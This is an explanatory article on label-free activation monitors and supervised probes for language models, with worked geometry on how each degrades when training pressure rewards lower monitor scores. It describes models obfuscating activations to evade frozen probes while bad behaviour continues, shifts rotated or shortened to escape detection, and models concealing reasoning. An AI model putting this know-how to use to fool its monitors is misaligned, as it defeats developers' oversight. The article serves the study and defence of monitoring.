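# Label-free activation monitors and supervised probes under optimization pressure

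## Monitors that read a model's activations, with and without labels

An activation monitor is a program that checks what a language model is doing without relying on the text it writes. It computes a score from some of the model's activations, the numbers the model produces internally while it processes a prompt or works on a task. A high score is meant to indicate a problem, such as a request for help with a weapon, a lie, or a task quietly abandoned. Developers build such monitors in two ways. A *supervised probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that the developer trains on activations labelled for the property to be detected. A *label-free monitor* is a score whose parameters and alarm threshold the developer sets without any labels of bad behaviour, most often by measuring how far the activations are from normal ones.

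Either kind of monitor can work well on a model that stays the same. But developers keep training their models, and some of that training may reward a model, deliberately or by accident, for activations that set off fewer alarms. Researchers don't yet know which kind still works after such training, which fails first, or why, though the evidence is growing fast. That evidence is hard to follow without knowing exactly what each monitor computes and what its builder had to know beforehand.

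### Activations, and why anyone reads them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. These vectors are the *activations*. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model common in this research, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 100 million numbers. Below, $h_t \in \mathbb{R}^d$ is the vector at token $t$ in one layer, and $H$ is the table of that layer's vectors for all $T$ tokens. Every monitor computes a single number from $H$.

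Monitoring activations is worthwhile because they can hold information that never reaches the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Tool-using agents can also fail in ways the output doesn't show. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies runs in which a customer-service agent stops before the job is done, raises no error and ends with a polite message. Successful runs can end with the same message, so the transcript may not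 show which runs failed.

For a while, the best way to monitor a model was to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The chain of thought may now be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites a similar finding from OpenAI, that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes a warning that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

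The other reason to monitor activations is cost, which may matter more to companies serving millions of users. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, estimate that using a second language model, the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost. A monitor that multiplies the activations by a fixed vector adds almost nothing, because the model already computes them to answer.

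### The supervised probe

A linear probe computes

$$s(H) = \sigma\big(w^\top f(H) + b\big), \qquad \text{with an alarm if } s(H) > \tau .$$

The function $f$ pools the vectors of all the tokens into a single vector. The weights $w$ hold one number per dimension, $b$ is a constant called the bias, $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The probe measures how far the pooled activation lies along the direction $w$, so moving the activation any distance at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the score.

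To find $w$ and $b$, the developer collects texts with labels $y_i$ (1 for bad, 0 for good) and minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_i \Big[\, y_i \log s(H_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-s(H_i)\big) \Big],$$

which punishes the probe for confident mistakes. The language model itself does not change. For Qwen2.5-7B the whole probe has 3,585 parameters.

How a probe pools activations across tokens affects what it can detect. The simplest choice is the mean, $f(H)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t$, but it dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train on the mean, but at run time they compute a score $s_t$ for every token, keep a running average $\text{EMA}_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}$, and take its highest value. If three tokens in a row score 1 and the other 997 score 0, the plain mean of the scores is 0.003, while the running average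 climbs through 0.5 and 0.75 to 0.875. A third variant, the suffix probe, appends a question asking whether the text is harmful and reads the activation at the last token. This takes a little more compute because the model has to process the question.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind met the same problem at full scale in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes read one middle layer of the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. With mean pooling, a linear probe missed 99% of these requests when they were buried in very long prompts. With an exponential moving average, it missed under 2%, but its false alarm rate on harmless long prompts rose from 0.5% to about 14%. Better designs use attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token, or take the maximum over short windows. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that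 combines the two, which missed 3% of the buried requests with a false alarm rate of 1.2%.

A probe learns from labels which of the many differences between texts matters. Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to extract information on biological weapons. Claude models wrote the prompts from a written set of rules on what is permitted, so the "human labels" here come from a machine applying those rules. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate and label much of their data. Besides training the probe's weights on labelled data, they used labelled validation data to set the threshold $\tau$, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and to pick the best of 100 training runs for each design.

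A label marks an example as bad but doesn't identify the feature that makes it bad. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, and it also separated lies from honest answers perfectly in science and history. But all the lies came from one roleplay template and all the honest answers came from short direct questions. Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned to detect the template.

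### Label-free scores

Most label-free monitors start from a *reference set*, examples that someone trusts to be normal, and measure distance from it. The standard measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the reference activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. The formula is easier to read along the principal directions $v_i$ of the reference set, the perpendicular axes along which its variance is $\lambda_i$:

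$$M(h)^2 = \sum_i \frac{\big(v_i^\top (h-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

In Mahalanobis distance, a squared deviation counts for more along axes where normal activations vary less. If normal activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a shift of 5 units adds 0.25 to the squared distance on the first axis and 25 on the second. Euclidean distance treats the two shifts as equal. *Trust The Typical* (2026) compared the two measures on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a passage, and found that Mahalanobis distance separated 2,000 toxic texts from 10,000 safe ones far better than Euclidean distance did.

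The price is the covariance matrix. At 4,096 dimensions it has 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer reference activations than dimensions it has no inverse. Naagarajan and Streif had 64 trusted runs to learn from on their main corpus, so they kept only the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each coordinate:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\Big\| \frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma} \Big\|_2 .$$

Dividing by $\sqrt d$ makes a typical trusted step score about 1 regardless of the model's width. The monitor reads $h_t$ at the last token before the agent acts and scores a run by its most abnormal step. Using $z_t$ instead of the full Mahalanobis distance ignores correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates always rise and fall together in normal runs, an activation with one high and the other low can look ordinary in $z_t$, but the full distance would flag it.

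*Reconstruction error* is a relative of the same idea. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the $k$ directions $V_k$ in which the reference set varies most. The monitor rebuilds each new activation from those directions alone and measures what is missing:

$$R_k(h) = \big\| (h-\mu) - V_kV_k^\top(h-\mu) \big\|^2 = \sum_{i>k} \big(v_i^\top(h-\mu)\big)^2 .$$

The PCA reconstruction error is the Mahalanobis sum without its first $k$ terms and without the division by variance. It cannot detect a deviation that stays inside the main directions, however extreme. An autoencoder replaces PCA with a neural network, in which an encoder $E$ compresses the activation and a decoder $D$ rebuilds it. The score is $\|h - D(E(h))\|^2$. Because both parts can be nonlinear, an autoencoder can fit a curved set of normal activations, while PCA can only fit a flat one. Both methods require the reference set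 and a choice of how much to compress.

*Residual rank* needs no reference set. Nyoma, who proposes it as a sign of deception, takes the matrix $H$ from one pass of the model and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies in each of its main directions:

$$RR(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i},$$

averaged over the layers. The value is the share of the total left over after the eight largest singular values. A text of eight tokens or fewer therefore scores exactly 0, since its matrix has at most eight singular values, and longer texts have more room to score high. When Nyoma padded short prompts with meaningless filler to match longer ones, their average rose from 0.160 to 0.179. A raw residual rank thus means little alone. Nyoma compares two passes on the same question, one honest and one deceptive, and presumes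 that the higher score belongs to the lie. Nobody has to say which pass is which, but somebody has to arrange for the pair to exist.

Pairs are also the raw material of *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), the best known attempt to find out what a model believes without labels. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, began from a piece of logic: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. CCS writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$), and runs both through the model. It then fits a linear probe $p(x)=\sigma(\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x)+b)$, where $\tilde\phi(x)$ is the normalised activation, by minimising the average over all pairs of

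$$\big[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The left-hand term enforces consistency by penalizing probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that output 0.5 for everything would minimize this term, so the loss also has a term for confidence, as *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.01. The final score for a question averages the two versions, $\frac12\big(p(x^+)+1-p(x^-)\big)$, which *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) describes as a guard against lopsided phrasing.

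A fitted CCS probe, like a supervised probe, consists of one direction and one bias. The two differ only in how the direction is found. The CCS loss contains no term for truth, so a probe can reach zero loss with any property that holds for exactly one member of every pair, by outputting 1 where the property holds and 0 where it doesn't. The most obvious such property is the word "Yes", which the normalisation is there to remove. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) shows that the next most prominent difference between the paired activations need not be knowledge either. A perfectly consistent probe also has the same loss as its mirror image, with true and false swapped, so something outside the loss must settle which end of the direction means "true".

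### How label-free is label-free?

Naagarajan and Streif give the term a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be a set of trusted successful runs, $D$ the monitor's score for a run, and $y$ the labels that mark failures. A monitor with parameters $\theta$ and threshold $\theta_{thr}$ is label-free if

$$\theta = \hat E(\mathcal{B}),\qquad \hat E \perp y,\qquad \theta_{thr} = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{D(b): b\in\mathcal{B}\}\big).$$

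The fitting procedure $\hat E$ uses only the trusted runs, no step uses a failure label, and the alarm threshold is a quantile of the trusted runs' scores. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the main setting, the threshold is the score that one trusted run in ten exceeds. Reference sets are small, which limits how low $\alpha$ can be set. With 64 runs, a 1% false-alarm rate would put the threshold at the edge of the data, where a single odd run would determine its value.

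They then prove that their own monitor is label-free. It adds three signals (the activation distance, whether a tool returned an error, and how far the run's text lies from trusted text), each rescaled by its mean and standard deviation on trusted runs. The weights are equal and fixed in advance, so every fitted quantity is a function of $\mathcal{B}$ alone. If the weights were tuned to maximise a measure of success against $y$, even with one gradient step, they would depend on $y$ and the monitor would no longer be label-free.

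The proof is sound and short, but the definition leaves out the decision about which runs belong in $\mathcal{B}$. "Successful" is an outcome, so the condition $\hat E\perp y$ only makes sense once $\mathcal{B}$ is given. Naagarajan and Streif assume that downstream events in a deployment reveal which runs succeeded. That is reasonable for a cancelled flight or a returned parcel, but if a model may be hiding something, we can't assume that a run that looks successful is one.

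Labels can also leak in through design choices. The monitor reads the final layer, which performed best in a comparison across layers that used failure labels. If that comparison guided the choice, the layer was fitted to $y$, which disqualifies the monitor as label-free just as tuned weights would. Naagarajan and Streif were stricter about how to combine the steps of a run. They chose the maximum in advance and kept it even after other rules did better on most of their datasets. Few papers are this careful, so readers should check how the layer was chosen in any result described as "unsupervised".

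The definition is also narrow. It strictly excludes CCS, which has no trusted runs or threshold drawn from them, even though CCS uses no labels for which answers are true. The broader sense given at the start (no label of bad behaviour in the parameters or the threshold) includes it. In practice, the methods differ in how much human knowledge they use and when they use it.

| Human knowledge | What someone has to supply | Typical methods |
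|---|---|---|
| Labelled bad behaviour | Examples of the harm and of its absence | Supervised probe |
| Labels for tuning | A labelled set for choosing the layer, pooling rule or direction of the score | Any otherwise label-free score tuned this way |
| Paired prompts | Two versions of each input, and a reason why the activations should differ | CCS, residual rank |
| Trusted normal data | Examples that someone vouches for | Mahalanobis distance, reconstruction error |
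| Raw traffic | Only the belief that bad behaviour is rare or unusual | The same distances, fitted on everything |

These categories overlap. Sadiekh and colleagues apply CCS to harmful and safe statements, and although the probe sees no labels, a person had to write matched pairs with one harmful statement in each. Naagarajan and Streif found that their activation distance stayed useful when about 30% of the calibration set consisted of unlabelled failures, which puts it close to the bottom row. Even the methods in that row rely on assumptions. A distance score equates bad with unusual, CCS equates belief with consistency, and residual rank equates lying with a hidden state that is harder to compress. These assumptions take the place of the labels used to train a probe, and each can be false.

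### Optimization pressure

*Optimization pressure* is training that rewards the model, directly or indirectly, for a lower monitor score. In the direct case the developer trains the model's weights $\phi$ to maximise something like

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r - \lambda\, s(H)\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for doing the task and $\lambda$ sets how much an alarm costs. Indirect pressure needs no such formula. A developer who throws out every training example that trips the monitor, or who keeps whichever version of a model trips it least, is also selecting for low scores.

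How much the training can learn about the monitor depends on the route the score takes. If training *passes gradients through the monitor*, calculus works out how each activation would have to move to lower the score. For a linear probe with mean pooling, the derivative with respect to each token's vector is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_t} = \frac{s(1-s)}{T}\, w ,$$

so the training receives the probe's own direction $w$ and can push every activation straight back along it. If training uses the score *only as a reward*, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the update is an average of $(r-\lambda s)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(\text{output})$, where $\pi_\phi$ is the probability the model gives to its output. Outputs with low scores become likelier, and the activations shift only as a side effect. The formula for $w$ appears nowhere in that update. The model has to sample an output with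 a lower score before training can reinforce it.

Whether the monitor changes with the model matters just as much. A *frozen monitor* keeps its parameters ($w$ and $b$, or $\mu$ and $\Sigma$) while the model trains. A *refitted monitor* gets new parameters from the changed model's activations, either once at the end or repeatedly during training. Refitting a probe means running the labelled examples through the model again. Refitting a distance means collecting a new reference set, which for an agent includes deciding again which runs to trust. Refitting is needed even without optimization pressure, since Naagarajan and Streif report that their reference does not transfer to a different agent.

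A monitor's score may fall during training for three reasons. The unwanted behaviour may have stopped. It may continue while the activations have changed to lower the score, which is *obfuscation*. Or the activations may have changed for reasons unrelated to the monitor, as they do in all training, and left its parameters out of date, which is *representation drift*. Testing the behaviour directly shows whether it stopped. If it continues, refitting the probe helps with the diagnosis. If a new probe finds the behaviour easily, the information is still in the activations and only the old direction is out of date. If the new probe also fails, the activations have changed in a way that refitting does not correct.

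### Measuring a monitor

The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but a deployed monitor does, so its owner will want to know its *recall at a fixed false-positive rate*. This is the share of bad cases the monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of good cases.

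AUROC and recall at a low false-positive rate can disagree badly. Suppose a monitor scores every bad case above 97% of the good cases and below the remaining 3%. Its AUROC is 0.97, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero. Another monitor scores half of the bad cases above every good case and the other half like random good cases. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it catches about half of the bad cases at the same false-positive rate. Training against a perfect monitor can turn it into the first of these by lowering the bad cases' scores slightly, to just below those of the highest-scoring good cases. AUROC would then fall only from 1.00 to 0.97, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from 100% to zero.

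Drift causes a different kind of loss. If training raises all scores by the same amount, their order doesn't change, so AUROC doesn't either. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate also stays the same if someone resets the threshold on the new model. With the old threshold, the monitor raises more false alarms. If all scores fall instead, it raises fewer alarms, and none if they fall far enough. Whether a monitor still works after training therefore depends on whether its threshold was reset for the new model.

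Cunningham and colleagues regard ordinary AUROC as unreliable at the low false-positive rates that production requires. They instead use log-space AUROC, which spaces false-positive rates logarithmically between 0.1% and 10%. Performance below a 1% false-positive rate then makes up half of the measure, compared with a hundredth of ordinary AUROC. Low false-positive rates matter most when failures are rare. At a 10% false-positive rate, the precision (the share of alarms that are real) of Naagarajan and Streif's detector is 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and 0.06 when 1% do. The detector is equally good in both cases, but precision falls because good runs outnumber failed ones by more. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using it to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review.

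### Where such monitors run today

Supervised probes are well ahead of label-free monitors in deployment. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that a linear probe with almost no extra computation matched a dedicated classifier that uses about 2% as much compute as the main model. Used as a first filter that passes suspicious prompts to a stronger classifier, the probe cut the whole system's compute more than tenfold with little loss in accuracy. They had not yet tested it against attackers who target the probe itself. At Google DeepMind, work by Kramár and colleagues led to the use of probes for cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. Sending about 8% of cases from the probe to a language model gave a lower error than either alone. Their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt.

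OpenAI uses activation probes to monitor its own models' behavior. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists these probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. The layers above them are a model that reviews flagged activity, then automated investigators, and finally human responders. According to a LessWrong post, *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, the probes check every token the model produces.

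So far, label-free methods have been used in practice mainly for investigation. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate text descriptions that someone has to interpret, whereas a monitor would produce a score. Lindsey now lists monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words among the main aims of Anthropic's interpretability team. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs already rely on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

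Most of this experience concerns people trying to misuse a model whose weights stay fixed. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a review on LessWrong, compares the Gemini probes with a newer Anthropic system that reads all layers at once. It notes that neither project examined whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade its probe.

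## What geometry and theory predict when a model is trained against its monitor

We can use geometry to predict some effects of optimization pressure on a monitor without training a model. If the activations have a simple enough distribution, each monitor's AUROC has a formula, which we can use to calculate how the AUROC changes when the activations move.

Suppose that on benign inputs the activations in one layer follow a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, with mean zero, a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Harmful inputs produce an identical cloud of points, but its centre lies 4 standard deviations away:

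$$h_{\text{benign}} \sim \mathcal N(0, I), \qquad h_{\text{harmful}} \sim \mathcal N(\delta, I), \qquad \|\delta\| = s = 4 .$$

Real activations are much less tidy, but any two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix take exactly this form once we rescale them by that matrix, as Mahalanobis distance does. The shift $s$ is then the Mahalanobis distance between their centres.

### Two dimensions

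Take $d=2$ and let the shift point along the horizontal axis. A linear probe with its weights along that axis scores an activation by its horizontal coordinate. Benign scores have mean 0, harmful scores have mean 4, and the difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one has mean 4 and variance 2. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) = \Phi(2.83) = 0.998 .$$

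*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) uses the same model to study probes for social bias and proves that no classifier, linear or not, can beat this value on two such clouds.

The Mahalanobis distance here is just the length of $h$. Its square follows a chi-squared distribution on benign inputs and a *noncentral* chi-squared distribution on harmful ones. The noncentrality is the squared Mahalanobis length of the shift, as *Wavelet-Packet-based Noise Signatures With Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Prediction* (2025) sets out, so here it is 16. In two dimensions a benign squared distance exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x/2}$. Averaging that over the harmful distribution gives the chance of ranking a pair wrongly, and

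$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{distance}} = 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-s^2/4} = 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-4} = 0.991 .$$

The distance score performs almost as well as the probe without using information about where harmful cases lie. The gap is wider at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe detects 95% of harmful cases and the distance score detects 87%.

### What happens when the shift moves

If training turns the harmful cloud's shift by an angle $\theta$ without changing its length, the frozen probe picks up only the part still lying along its weights, and its AUROC becomes $\Phi(s\cos\theta/\sqrt2)$. The AUROC falls slowly at first, to 0.993 at 30° and 0.92 at 60°, then reaches 0.5 at 90°. Beyond 90°, the frozen probe ranks harmful cases below benign ones. The distance score stays at 0.991 throughout because the length of the shift hasn't changed, and a probe refitted on the new activations returns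 to 0.998.

The difference between the two means can turn without hurting the probe, though. If it changes from $(4, 0)$ to $(4, 7)$, it turns by about 60°, but its horizontal part is still 4 and the frozen probe still scores 0.998. Watching the angle alone would therefore raise false alarms about the monitor. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*: the direction in which a concept changes the activations can differ from the direction that best detects it.

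If the shift vanishes at the monitored layer, the two clouds of activations coincide, and any score computed there, including one from a fitted probe, separates them no better than chance (0.5).

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire describe both of these changes and a third, in which a concept stays in the layer but in a nonlinear form. Which monitors still work depends on that form. Suppose, in the example, that half of the harmful activations sit 4 units to the right and half 4 units to the left. The halves cancel in the mean, so every linear probe scores 0.5, even a refitted one. The distance score doesn't depend on the sign, so it stays at 0.991. Suppose instead that the harmful activations have the same mean as the benign ones and the same spread on each axis, but their two coordinates are always equal. A classifier that checks whether the coordinates match separates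 the two groups perfectly. Linear probes are at chance, and the distance score is slightly worse than chance because this arrangement puts more of the harmful points near the centre.

| Harmful activations (two dimensions) | Frozen linear probe | Refitted linear probe | Best possible classifier | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shift of 4 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| Shift turned by 90° | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.991 |
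| Half shifted right, half left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| No shift, coordinates always equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| No difference at this layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So a distance score covers every direction in which the mean might move, but not every way in which two distributions can differ.

The change we should expect from training depends on the monitor. A penalty on a linear probe's score acts only along the probe's weights $w$, so training can satisfy it completely by turning the shift until it is orthogonal to $w$. The gradient of the squared Mahalanobis distance, $2\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, is nonzero for a deviation in any direction, so turning the shift doesn't satisfy a penalty on that distance. Training has to shorten the shift or change the difference into a form that the distance doesn't measure.

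Fel and colleagues also have a theorem on why a concept comes back after something removes it. In their toy model, a matrix $W$ turns the input into activations, a fixed projection $P$ deletes the directions that carry an unwanted feature $x_\bullet$, and a linear readout $w$ (here the model's own output weights, not a probe's) makes a prediction from what is left. They treat the projection as the limit of a very strong penalty. Under gradient descent, the column of $W$ that encodes the feature changes at the rate

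$$\dot W_\bullet = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[e\,x_\bullet],$$

where $e$ is the prediction error. The old encoding stays frozen, since no gradient reaches it. A new one grows along $Pw$, the direction the readout already uses for everything else. It starts growing immediately, because the right-hand side doesn't depend on how much of the new encoding exists. Its speed depends on how strongly the error correlates with the missing feature, or in other words on how much the feature would help with the task.

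If large models behave like this, a frozen probe is most at risk where the behaviour it is meant to detect is most useful to the model. These are presumably the behaviours developers most want to catch. But a refitted linear probe can find a feature that grows back along a readable direction, as it did in most of the settings Fel and colleagues tested.

### The same example in 4,096 dimensions

The distance score performs better in two dimensions than in 4,096, a realistic width for a language model. With the shift still at 4, the probe's AUROC remains 0.998 in the larger space because the probe doesn't use the other 4,095 directions.

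The distance score adds up squared deviations from every direction, and nearly all of them are noise. For benign activations, the squared distance has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. For harmful ones, the noncentral chi-squared distribution has mean $d+s^2$ and variance $2d+4s^2$. The means are therefore 4,096 and 4,112, a gap of 16, while each distribution has a standard deviation of about 91. Both are close to normal at this size, so

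$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{distance}} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{4d+4s^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{16}{128}\right) = 0.55 .$$

At a threshold with 1% false alarms, the distance score now catches 1.6% of harmful cases. The probe still catches 95%.

In 4,096 dimensions, almost all benign activations lie in a thin shell of radius 64 (the square root of 4,096) around the mean, and their distances from the mean vary by about 0.7. Shifting the harmful cloud by 4 standard deviations moves its typical radius only from 64 to 64.12, because the shift is nearly at right angles to the line from the mean to almost any given point.

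Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for $s$ gives the shift that the distance score would need.

| Dimensions | Probe AUROC at a shift of 4 | Distance AUROC at a shift of 4 | Shift needed for a distance AUROC of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 0.998 | 0.81 | 5.7 |
| 256 | 0.998 | 0.69 | 7.6 |
| 1,024 | 0.998 | 0.60 | 10.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.998 | 0.55 | 14.7 |

A probe needs a shift of only 2.3 for the same AUROC, whatever the dimension. Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016), in *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, prove a general version of this result for outliers that lie in a few directions. As the dimension grows, the average gap in squared distance between an outlier and a normal point stays fixed, while the spread of that gap grows with the square root of the dimension. They describe the probability that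 the outlier scores higher as falling toward zero, but their proposition puts the limit at one half, which is chance.

High dimension also hurts a frozen probe, for a different reason. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 1/64. If the shift moved to a random new direction, the frozen probe's AUROC would land within about 0.02 of chance. In a real layer, any unrelated direction would therefore be roughly as bad for the probe as the full right-angle turn that looked like a worst case in the two-dimensional example.

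A distance score's robustness to turning helps less if pressure also shortens the harmful shift. Suppose the shift starts at 15, where the distance score reaches 0.96. If pressure shortens the shift to 4, the distance score drops to 0.55, while a probe refitted along the remaining shift still reaches 0.998. The harmful cloud can escape a distance score by coming within several standard deviations of the benign one, without merging with it, and can still carry a lot of information that a labelled probe could read.

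### The price of covering every direction

No score does fundamentally better than Mahalanobis distance at detecting a shift in an unknown direction. *Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model* (2017) shows that a test based on squared length works when the squared shift is large compared with the square root of the dimension. Here the squared shift is 16 and the square root of the dimension is 64, so the condition is not met. *Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models* (Chhor, Mukherjee and Sen, 2022) gives the matching lower bound. Any test that must detect a shift in every possible direction needs a shift of order $d^{1/4}$, which is 8 for 4,096 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

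Their result also shows that sparse shifts are easier to detect. If only $k$ coordinates move and $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt d$, the required shift falls to the order of $\sqrt{k\log(1+d/k^2)}$. For a single coordinate that is about 3 instead of 8, again up to a constant. But this test requires knowing the coordinate system in which the shift is sparse, and a shift that changes direction may spread over many coordinates.

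A developer can regain sensitivity by measuring distance in fewer directions. The AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.81 with 64 directions that contain the whole shift, but it is 0.5 with 64 that miss it. Archimbaud and colleagues choose the directions without labels, by comparing the ordinary covariance matrix with one built from fourth moments, which weights extreme points more heavily. This finds directions in which a small group of outliers stands apart. They designed the method for manufacturing data with more observations than dimensions, in which at most about 2% of parts are faulty. The method can only find these directions if the outliers are in the data, so for a model it would have to run on real traffic rather than a clean reference set. Once the directions are fixed, a shift can move outside them, just as it can move away from a probe's direction, so a distance on a chosen subspace is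 partway between the two kinds of monitor and has some of the weaknesses of each.

Averaging over tokens makes a shift easier to detect if the shift persists from token to token. Suppose each token is an independent draw with the same shift of 4. Averaging 14 activation vectors and then computing the distance of the average gives an AUROC of 0.95, because averaging shrinks the noise but not the shift. Computing each token's distance first and then averaging the distances takes 174 tokens to reach the same AUROC. Real tokens are far from independent, so both methods would need more tokens in practice, but it still matters whether the averaging comes before or after the distance calculation.

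The probe reaches 0.998 only if the developer knows the direction of the shift exactly, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from labelled examples. In 4,096 dimensions, a simple probe whose weights are the difference between the two class averages has an AUROC of about 0.87 with 100 labelled examples of each class. With 1,000 of each it reaches 0.989, and with ten of each it falls to about 0.65, still better than the distance score's 0.55 in the same setting. Hai and Li prove that some dependence on dimension is unavoidable. For any learning rule, there is a distribution of this type on which its excess error is at least of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions the data really occupy.

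The example's weakest point as a model of real activations is probably its separation of 4. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) observes that a few directions usually explain almost all the variance in a neural network's activations. It hypothesises that Mahalanobis distance works because of the remaining directions, where normal inputs hardly vary. A small movement in those directions can amount to many standard deviations. Hai and Li estimated separations of about 8 to 40 in six open models for sentence pairs that differ in an explicit demographic marker, such as "he" and "she". In 4,096 dimensions, the distance score would have an AUROC of 0.69 at a separation of 8 and above 0.99 at 20. However, an explicit word is easy to encode, and a concealed intention may well separate the activations less. The formula gives the separation below which the distance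 score stops working, but the separation for a particular behaviour has to be measured.

### Must bad behaviour leave a trace?

One argument for activation monitors seems to avoid these problems. A model's output is a function of its activations, so the model can't behave differently unless its activations differ too. Training therefore can't remove every internal trace of a difference in behavior while that difference remains.

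The argument is correct. The later layers compute the next-token probabilities only from $H$, one layer's vectors for all tokens so far, so two inputs that lead to different probabilities must have different $H$. If some judge could recognise the harm from those probabilities, then running the later layers on $H$ and giving the result to the judge is itself a detector on $H$. This detector may be as complicated as the rest of the model and the judge together, and the argument doesn't guarantee that a simpler one exists.

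Most monitors read much less than $H$, often a single vector. The difference may be on tokens that the monitor skips, or the chosen layer may hold only the inputs that the model later combines into a decision. This is the row of the worked example where the clouds coincide, since the information exists but is not in the vectors the monitor uses.

The information may also be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Fel and colleagues tested this in DINOv2, an image model, using pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds. At the ninth layer they applied LEACE, a method that makes the average activation the same for both backgrounds. The original linear probe for the background fell to an AUROC of 0.44, and a refitted one reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe on the same activations stayed above 0.98. The background information remained in the covariances, which still had different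 orientations for land and water. Two layers later the linear probes worked again, because a network's nonlinear layers can multiply features together and so turn a difference in covariance back into a difference in averages. Linear probes at layer nine alone would have wrongly suggested that the background information was gone.

Fel and colleagues separate these cases by ranking monitors according to how much of the original monitor must change before the concept is readable again. The options are to reuse the old probe, refit a linear one, refit a nonlinear one, move to another layer, or give the input or output to a different model. The last option may catch the behaviour, but it gives no information about what the shaped model represents.

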